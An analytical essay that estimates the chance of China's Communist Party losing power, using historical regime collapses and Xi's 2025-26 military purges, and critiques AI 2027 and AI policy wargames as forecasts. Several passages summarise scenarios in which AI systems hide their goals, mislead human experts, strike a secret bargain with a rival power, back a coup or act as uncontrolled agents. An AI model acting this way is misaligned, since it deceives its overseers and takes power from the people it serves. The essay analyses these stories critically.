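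Argentina's military regime fell after it invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and surrendered to Britain in June. Its president, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost office within days, and the country elected a civilian president in October 1983. But the regime was already unpopular and in an economic crisis when it invaded, and military regimes are the least durable kind in the table. Its officers could also return to their barracks and keep their careers, while China's Party officials have no comparable alternative.

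Saddam Hussein survived a worse defeat in 1991. The revolts that followed reached most of Iraq's 18 provinces, but much of his Republican Guard had escaped from Kuwait intact and stayed loyal.

These five defeats are too few to yield a rate, and such famous cases may not be representative. They suggest that a defeat is most dangerous to a regime when it breaks the army's loyalty. Losing an AI race would do this less directly than losing a war, because no conscripts would die and the country would lose no territory. A country can also fall far behind a rival without its regime collapsing. North Korea has been poorer than South Korea for about half a century, and its regime survived a famine in the 1990s.

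### Why the Soviet Union collapsed

The Soviet collapse is the strongest precedent for the idea that losing a technological competition can bring down a Communist superpower, because it happened without a war between the rivals. By the early 1980s Soviet computing was roughly a decade behind America's, and much of the industry had been copying IBM's designs since the late 1960s. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, warned that electronics were transforming conventional weapons. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later reported a conversation in which Ogarkov said the Soviet Union couldn't catch up without an economic revolution, and wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution.

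Arms competition added to the strain. Western estimates commonly put Soviet military spending at around 15% of national output, more than twice the American share. The best engineers and materials went to weapons instead of the civilian economy.

But the Soviet Union had carried a burden of this kind for decades, and it was stable when Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985. The economy was still growing, though slowly, and there was no mass unrest. If Reagan's missile shield had bankrupted the country, Soviet military spending should have surged in response, but American intelligence estimates show no great surge. The lag gave Soviet leaders a reason to try something new, and it probably helped Gorbachev persuade his generals to accept arms cuts, but it didn't force him to choose the reforms he did.

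Gorbachev's economic reforms weakened central planning without creating working markets. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, which cut the Soviet Union's main source of foreign currency. The government printed money to cover its deficits, and goods disappeared from the shops. Gorbachev also relaxed censorship, held competitive elections in 1989 and ended the Communist Party's legal monopoly on power in March 1990. The worst of the economic crisis came after these political reforms, so it can't have been their original cause.

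Open politics gave nationalists an opportunity to challenge the union. The Soviet Union consisted of 15 republics, each with its own government and a formal right to secede, and Russians made up barely half of the population. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. The most damaging challenge came from Russia itself, which elected Boris Yeltsin as its president in June 1991. Even then, collapse wasn't certain. Three months earlier, about three-quarters of voters in the nine republics that fully took part in a referendum had supported keeping a reformed union.

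Gorbachev's reluctance to use force mattered as much as nationalism did. In 1989 he let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall instead of sending in troops. Soviet soldiers killed demonstrators in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius between 1989 and 1991, but he never ordered a sustained crackdown. In August 1991 hardliners confined him to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm Yeltsin's headquarters, and the coup collapsed in three days. The failed coup destroyed what authority the central government had left. Ukraine voted for independence on 1 December, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

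Technological lag therefore helps explain why Soviet leaders wanted reform, but political opening and nationalism explain why the state broke up. The leaders' refusal to use force explains why it broke up in six years and with little bloodshed. China in 1989 was much poorer than the Soviet Union and further behind the United States in technology, but its leaders used the army against protesters and the regime survived.

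China also differs from the Soviet Union in ways that make a similar collapse less likely. More than 90% of its people are Han Chinese, and its provinces have no right to secede. Its leaders have studied the Soviet collapse for decades. According to a leaked account of a speech in late 2012, Xi told officials that nobody in Moscow had been man enough to resist. If he concluded that China was losing to American AI, he would be more likely to tighten control than to hold competitive elections. A successor might choose differently, but even Gorbachev's reforms took years to undermine the state.

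### What outsiders have achieved

Governments have often tried to speed up the fall of rival regimes. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke identified 64 covert American attempts to change a foreign government between 1947 and 1989, of which about 40% put an American-backed government in power. Most successes came in weak states or from helping parties that were already competing in elections. Early attempts inside the Communist world failed. From 1949, American and British intelligence sent exiles into Albania, where the security forces caught or killed many of them. The CIA also flew agents into China during the Korean War. China captured two American officers on one of these flights in 1952 and held them for about 20 years. The CIA supported Tibetan guerrillas into the late 1960s without threatening the Communist Party's rule.

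Alexander Downes, another political scientist, studied about 120 cases since 1816 in which a foreign power removed a leader. He found that imposing a new government makes civil war more likely and usually doesn't improve relations between the two countries. One reason is that soldiers from the defeated army scatter with their weapons. Another is that the new leader has to satisfy both the foreign patron and the population, who want different things. If he obeys the patron, people at home rebel, and if he doesn't, the patron may turn on him. In *AI 2027*, China holds elections after the coup but ends up under a world government that the United States controls. The new Chinese government would soon face the problem Downes describes, unless AI kept the peace.

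Iran's regime has faced the most direct recent test. On the first day of its June 2025 war with Iran, Israel killed the head of Iran's armed forces and the commander of its Revolutionary Guards. Israel's prime minister urged Iranians to rise up, but no uprising followed. When mass protests broke out that winter, mainly over the economy, the security forces killed thousands of people and did not split. The American and Israeli attacks that began in February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and senior clerics named his son Mojtaba as his successor in March. Under Geddes and colleagues' definition, this was a change of leader within the same regime.

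Iran was far weaker than its attackers, its economy was in crisis and much of its population wanted the regime gone. Yet the regime held together under bombing, as Levitsky and Way would expect of one of the 20 revolutionary regimes. An American AI lead might make covert action far more effective, but it would have to overcome a Chinese state that is stronger than Iran's and has nuclear weapons.

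### The Party's own crises

The Party has survived several crises that would have destroyed many other governments. In most of them its leaders fell out with one another, and in two of them the army showed signs of splitting.

| Crisis | Did the leadership split? | Did the army split? |
|---|---|---|
| Famine, 1959–61 | Yes, over Mao's economic policies | No, although Mao purged the defence minister and the chief of staff |
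| Cultural Revolution, 1966–76 | Yes, violently | Briefly in Wuhan in 1967, and at the top in 1971 |
| Tiananmen protests, 1989 | Yes, over martial law | One army commander refused to lead his troops |
| Covid protests, 2022 | Not visibly | No, and the police acted without it |

At a meeting at Lushan in 1959, Defence Minister Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise rapidly, which was already causing hunger. Mao took the criticism as a personal attack and replaced Peng with Lin Biao. Huang Kecheng, the army's chief of staff, supported Peng and also lost his post, but no troops rebelled. The policies continued, and tens of millions of people died. Other leaders later persuaded Mao to retreat, but none tried to end Party rule.

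Mao himself nearly wrecked the Party in the Cultural Revolution. He encouraged students and workers to attack officials, and the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, died in custody. In July 1967 soldiers and workers in Wuhan seized two of Mao's envoys. The local commander at least tolerated this, but the defiance ended within days. Lin Biao, by then Mao's chosen successor, died in a plane crash in Mongolia in 1971 while fleeing after an alleged coup plot. In October 1976, a month after Mao's death, his successor Hua Guofeng and senior military figures had four of Mao's closest radical allies arrested, including his widow. The arrests were close to a coup, but they changed only who ran the regime.

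The 1989 protests brought the Party closest to the kind of breakdown in Svolik's Romanian example. General Secretary Zhao Ziyang opposed martial law. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army near Beijing, refused to lead his men into the city, and seven retired senior officers signed a letter against sending troops. The army replaced Xu, and his unit went in without him. Deng Xiaoping held the regime together largely through personal authority. He chaired the Central Military Commission and had fought beside many of the older generals.

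China's leadership was not similarly divided during the protests of November 2022. Xi had filled the Standing Committee with allies a month earlier. Police dispersed the crowds, and the government then removed their main grievance by ending most Covid restrictions. Satisfying people who had lost their jobs to AI would be harder.

In all four crises, the leader either had unquestioned authority over the army or didn't need to use it. Xi has never had to order soldiers to fire on a large crowd in Beijing. He also lacks the wartime reputation of Mao and Deng, and he has recently removed most of the generals who would have to relay such an order.

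### The military purges of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the military commission, and Miao Hua, formerly the army's top political officer. In January 2026 it announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the other vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reported that Zhang and Liu lost their seats on the state's version of the commission in August and their Party membership in September. Zhang's fall was the most surprising, because his father had been a close friend of Xi's father and many people saw Zhang as Xi's closest military ally.

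The two expulsions were part of a much wider purge. By 20 February 2026, Xi had purged or possibly purged 41 of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or reached that rank later, according to a CSIS (2026) database. The California broadcaster KEYT reported the study's totals for the two highest ranks as 36 confirmed purges since 2022 and another 65 officers missing or possibly purged. The unconfirmed cases may include officers who stopped appearing in public because they were ill or had retired.

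The official charges leave it unclear whether there was a real split. In *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), Xinhua accused the two men of taking bribes, forming "self-serving cliques" and being disloyal to the Party. The army's newspaper presented their removal as ending a political danger, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026). But the Party often describes fallen officials as disloyal, and no public evidence shows that Zhang planned to act against Xi.

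The army's response is more informative than the charges. No unit is known to have resisted, and no general spoke out. In October the Central Committee confirmed the purges and promoted Zhang Shengmin, the army's anti-corruption chief, to the Politburo. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) notes that Zhang and Xi were then the military commission's only members. Levitsky and Way argue that mass purges under Stalin and Mao showed how cohesive their regimes were, because the leaders could remove so many colleagues without provoking a revolt. On that view, the events of 2026 suggest Xi was secure.

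The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports a similar view among diplomats and analysts, who think the purges probably strengthened Xi's grip but weakened the army's readiness for war. Zhang Youxia was the most senior officer with combat experience, which he gained in the 1979 war with Vietnam. Fravel's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* (2026) describes the commission as "organizationally decapitated". CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that by August newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts.

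Svolik distinguishes dictators whose allies can still threaten to remove them from "established autocrats", who have grown too powerful for that. Insiders rarely overthrow established autocrats, who tend to leave power through death, foreign invasion or a popular uprising. In 2012 Svolik credited China's regular meetings and formal rules with keeping power shared among its leaders, but Xi has since weakened several of those limits. If he is now an established autocrat, a coup is unlikely while he is healthy, but the Party may have no agreed way to replace him once his health fails.

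### Adjusting the rate for China

Xi's control of the army and China's wealth are both reasons to go below the starting estimate of 6–10%. Most of the revolutionary regimes in the data were poor, and several depended on a foreign patron, whereas China has large resources of its own and its police have better surveillance than any earlier regime had.

Xi Jinping is 73 and has no obvious successor, which is a reason to estimate a higher risk that the regime will fall. Analysts widely expect him to begin a fourth five-year term in 2027, which would end when he is 79. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimate the risks of coups and revolutions partly from leaders' health. A sick leader can no longer credibly promise future rewards, so his allies have reason to look for a replacement. Xi's concentration of power adds to the risk,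 since Geddes and colleagues find that personal dictatorships fall at about the same rate as their dictators. Slower growth and unemployed graduates could make a succession struggle harder to contain.

These adjustments roughly cancel out, so a 5–10% chance that the regime falls within five years still seems reasonable if there is no war. An American AI lead alone should raise that chance only slightly, because in none of these cases did a technological lag bring down a revolutionary regime within five years. Fewer than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to democracy, so the chance of a fall followed by elections, as in *AI 2027*, is at most about 5%.

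Losing a war over Taiwan would be far more dangerous to the Party. It would kill soldiers, most of whom have no siblings because of the former one-child policy, and discredit Xi, who promised to restore the country's strength. It would also test generals he had only recently promoted. The Party could still survive, as Saddam Hussein did after the 1991 Gulf War, but the estimated chance of its fall might reasonably rise to a quarter or more. The largest threat to the Party from an AI race may therefore be that its leaders start a war because they fear losing the race.

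## How far the scenarios can be trusted as forecasts

History suggests a 5–10% chance that the Party loses power within five years. A convincing account of how AI would bring it down could justify a higher figure. *AI 2027* has the only detailed account, so its method for deciding what China would do matters.

### How the writers worked

Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present and repeatedly asked "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over, and did this many times. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs.

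The commenters included dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on AI technology. The writers don't say in their introduction how many of the commenters knew China well, or who played China in the exercises. Their own short biographies mention AI research, AI policy, forecasting and blogging, but no work on China.

The scenario writers have a good forecasting record, but mostly on technology. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario foresaw $100 million training runs and AIs that reason step by step in text. It also forecast chip export controls, but those were a political decision made in Washington, not Beijing. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Most questions in forecasting contests resolve within a year or two, so skill at them is weaker evidence of an ability to predict a coup in 2030.

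Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one of the exercises that the group has run since publication. A dozen people took part, and each half-hour round represented a few months. One person played the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll decided its values. With only a dozen players to represent every important actor, there is little room for factions inside the Party. The organisers also set the speed of AI progress in advance to match *AI 2027*. If they ran the earlier exercises in a similar way, the 25 games were not independent tests, because they shared premises.

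The writers consider their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest because it mostly extends existing trends. They think the progress they describe in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Beijing's year-long merger of AI research would be useless if progress took ten weeks, but would finish with four years to spare if it took five years. They write that by October 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of AIs smarter than they are, which is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

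Nearly all of this stated uncertainty is about AI rather than Chinese politics. Yet the chapter on China's awakening is set in mid-2026, within the better-grounded period, and three of its four claims that outsiders could check by December 2026 were wrong or almost certainly wrong. Trends in computing power were evidently little help in predicting what a General Secretary would do.

### What policy games show about Beijing

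Several other groups have run games about advanced AI, but in some of them nobody plays China. RAND's exercises simulate a meeting of senior American security officials advising the President during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence learns that the Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has built something like AGI and asks for government help.

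Players who expected the first country to build AGI to gain a lasting advantage advised more aggressive action, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The Chinese project was scripted, so the six runs are evidence about how Americans would react to such a project, not about whether Beijing would start one.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another report in the series, covers four runs of an exercise that began with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Players wanted very different responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI acting alone. They then learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, so anyone who had favoured acting against China had picked the wrong target. These exercises last two hours and require no preparation. RAND uses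 them to find out which questions and capabilities would matter in a crisis, a more modest aim than forecasting.

When someone plays China in an American game, that person is often American. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a game that Stanford's Hoover Institution held in autumn 2025, in which Washington staffers and China specialists apparently played senior Chinese commanders during a crisis over Taiwan. The game was set in May 2026, but in reality Xi had by then put Zhang Youxia, the most prominent of those commanders, under investigation. Specialists can know Chinese doctrine well, but they can't know which commanders will still be in their posts.

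Games in which China makes its own choices have sometimes ended in violence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, in which governments that fall behind sometimes resort to military action. This somewhat supports the fear that a losing China would attack. But the game puts its players in a race from the start, and its designers want it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as explore possible futures. It can show that people think of attacking, but not how often a real government would do so.

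One exercise that Kokotajlo helped to organise included a war between the United States and China, although its AIs were fairly benign, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*. Neither ending of *AI 2027* contains such a war, so the published story doesn't cover everything that players did. A count of how the 25 exercises ended would be useful despite their limits, but the introduction to *AI 2027* gives only the number of exercises.

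The AI Futures Project has also tested a more capable China in an exercise called "Optimal China", where Beijing's leaders were competent and regarded both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. The other players behaved roughly as the organisers expect real people to. China still couldn't get a pause, because it had little to offer an American government that was ahead and unworried, and even Brazil, a trading partner, was afraid to back its proposal. The AIs won easily, whereas the humans had won easily in an earlier exercise with a competent and frightened American government.

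One game of each kind is weak evidence, and "Optimal China" began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have done better by pressing harder for a deal early on. Still, the contrast between the games partly supports *AI 2027*, in which an American vote decides the outcome. If the United States has most of the chips, its choices may matter more than China's.

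The same game produced a danger that the written scenarios leave out. In it, missile strikes destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power. Each month of Taiwanese chip production was then larger relative to what remained, which made Taiwan even more valuable. An attack on data centres could therefore give both countries a stronger reason to fight over the island.

The players in these games risked nothing, whereas a member of the Politburo who orders a blockade of Taiwan might lose his career, his freedom or his life. The games are useful for finding moves that a writer working alone would overlook. But they are weak evidence of what Beijing would choose, because they mostly reflect what Americans interested in AI believe about it.

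### Scenarios with a purpose

Anthropic stands to gain more from its preferred policies than just a shortage of chips for its competitors. It also asks Washington to promote exports of American AI, and in its preferred future, Chinese AI companies barely compete outside a small group of autocracies.

The company openly states the policy it wants, but the scenarios it chose favour that policy. Washington either tightens controls and gains a long lead, or fails to act and loses most of its lead. The company omits two other possibilities. Washington might tighten controls and still find China close behind because ideas leak, or it might leave the controls as they are and stay well ahead because American companies have more money and customers. If all four scenarios were included, it would be much less obvious that the policy decides the outcome.

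Independent forecasters have interests too. The AI Futures Project wants governments to take superintelligence seriously, and an alarming story attracts more readers than a dull one. Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns, and in one ending of *AI 2027*, technology from OpenBrain, which resembles OpenAI, kills everyone. That makes it hard to accept some readers' view that the scenario flatters OpenAI because OpenBrain absorbs its American rivals' computing power in the other ending.

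Think tanks have less to gain from their scenarios, but their scenario grids are also less useful as forecasts. RAND's eight futures include "The New '90s", in which centralised AGI development strengthens the United States while others trail behind, and "The Corked Bottle", in which the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction. RAND chose the eight for their impact, so a reader can't tell whether it would give "The Corked Bottle" a 1% chance or a 20% chance, and nobody has argued that all eight are equally likely. CNAS's framework (2026) organises policymakers' choices by phase, from neither state having AGI to both having it. This helps officials prepare for each phase, but they would still need to decide which one deserves most of their time.

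### Multiplying the steps

A forecast of the Party's fate has to get five steps right, from who leads to whether the regime survives. The chance that a story gets all five right is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened:

P(all five) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

A scenario that depends on five steps has about an 8% chance of happening if each step has a 60% chance, and about a 33% chance if each has an 80% chance. The Party's fall in the "slowdown" ending needs at least seven steps, from an AI that hides its goals to an army that stands aside. Its chance is about 3% if each step has a 60% chance, and about 21% if each has an 80% chance.

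The phrase "given that the earlier ones have happened" makes a large difference, because the steps share causes. Suppose there is an even chance of a fast intelligence explosion, which would make the lead larger, more valuable and easier to notice. If it happens, each of the five steps has a 90% chance, and otherwise each has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, as before, but the chance of all five is about 30%. Someone who treated the steps as independent would greatly underestimate the probability of the whole story.

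One assumption can also make another less likely. For example, a wide US lead is less likely if Beijing recognises the race early, because it can then pool its chips and narrow the lead.

A scenario can be less likely than its outcome, because the outcome could come about in other ways. The Party could fall through a lost war or a struggle over who succeeds Xi, for example, without any AI changing sides. A critic can make almost any event look very unlikely by dividing one route to it into enough steps and ignoring the other routes.

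People overestimate how likely a story is more often than they underestimate it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States that year. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the first, but the estimates for it were about three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

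The "slowdown" ending has the same structure. A rushed safety method explains why DeepCent's AI is disloyal, the disloyalty explains the secret bargain, and the bargain explains the coup. Each detail makes the whole story less probable, even though it makes the next detail more believable. A story also has to choose one date, and readers remember it even when the forecasts behind it cover a wide range. A review of *AI 2027* in *Inference*, an online magazine, points out that one of the forecasters' 80% ranges for the time needed to master a particular skill ran from two weeks to 18 months. Another, for making the AI fast and cheap enough, ran from one month to four years.

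Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that writing out a full scenario makes them notice questions they would otherwise miss, and that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. They also offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Their defence of being specific is a good one, since critics could check the accuracy of the chapter on China's awakening only because it named a date, a policy and a power station.

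The defence works less well for the Party's fall, because the scenario's account of the coup gives a specialist on the Chinese army almost nothing to check. The scenario is much more specific about the theft of Agent-2, in which about 25 servers each leak some 4% of the model, in pieces of roughly 100 gigabytes, within two hours. A security engineer can find the weak point in that account.

### How the two governments are drawn

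American politics in *AI 2027* is crowded even before the vote on Agent-4, while Chinese politics takes place almost entirely around one man.

| Before the vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AI companies | Lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain | Merge on the General Secretary's orders |
| Senior officials | Disagree about nationalising OpenBrain | Hawks and doves give advice |
| Company staff | Protest against a plan to replace the chief executive | Move towards life in a secure zone |
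| Leaks | A whistleblower gives a memo to the press | None |
| Legislature | Subpoenas officials and executives | Absent |
| Public | More than twice as many disapprove of OpenBrain as approve | Absent |

China has factions in the story, but their range of opinion is narrow. In August 2027 the doves suggest trying harder to steal American model weights, perhaps by breaking into a data centre, while the hawks want action against Taiwan. No one in Beijing leaks, resigns or disobeys after losing an argument.

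AI Futures Project kept this imbalance when it wrote a new version of the scenario in 2026. It gave OpenBrain two strong American competitors but left DeepCent as China's only important developer, although the real Chinese field was just as crowded. In the new version, the Chinese do hesitate after Washington publishes evidence that Agent-4 is dangerous. Their experts can't agree on what the evidence means, and DeepCent freezes its stolen copies. But DeepCent's own AI is already misleading those experts. As in the "slowdown" ending, only the United States has help from an AI that might be loyal.

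Anthropic notes that executives at Chinese AI companies complain of chip shortages, while officials and state media call the American controls futile. In its scenarios for 2028, however, this disagreement has no effect on what Beijing does.

Treating China as a single actor is partly reasonable, because outsiders see little of what Xi's officials argue about, and a forecaster who invented detailed factions might only add errors. But this simplification most weakens the boldest predictions about China. The prediction of the AI companies' merger leaves out their investors and founders, and the prediction of the coup leaves out the officers who would carry it out or prevent it.

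The portrayal of the American side may also be unrealistic. The *Inference* reviewer objects to a scene in which the committee overseeing OpenBrain is "jubilant" at the chance to beat China, and to a President who casually bets that Beijing won't fight. The reviewer argues that great powers fear anything that could undermine nuclear deterrence, even their own advantage. The reviewer is right about the danger but probably overestimates how much American officials would fear it. The Treasury Secretary already treats the American lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and some officials would surely celebrate a decisive lead.

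### What Washington took from the story

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

In the scenario, China asks for a pause and the United States refuses. Vance's worry is still fair, since China also steals an American model and might cheat on a pause. But a reader who remembered the plot accurately would have at least as much reason to worry that the United States would refuse one.

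Many other readers took the scenario as a warning about China. Critics blame the writing, because spies, stolen weights and troop movements around Taiwan drive much of the plot, and a reader who doesn't already fear AI takeover may conclude that beating China matters most. Defenders reply that officials in Washington had been preoccupied with Chinese competition for years, and that getting a vice president to discuss a pause at all was an achievement. Both views are plausible, because Vance may have feared China before he read the scenario and found that fear confirmed by it.

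Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't want this, since they prefer the committee's choice to slow down. But they can't control which parts officials remember, and Scott Alexander's job was to make the text exciting.

The forecast's influence also makes it harder to score. If American companies improve their security because they read about the theft of Agent-2, and no theft happens, the prediction will have failed partly because people believed it. Belief in the forecast could also help make it look correct, if American fear of a race provokes one.
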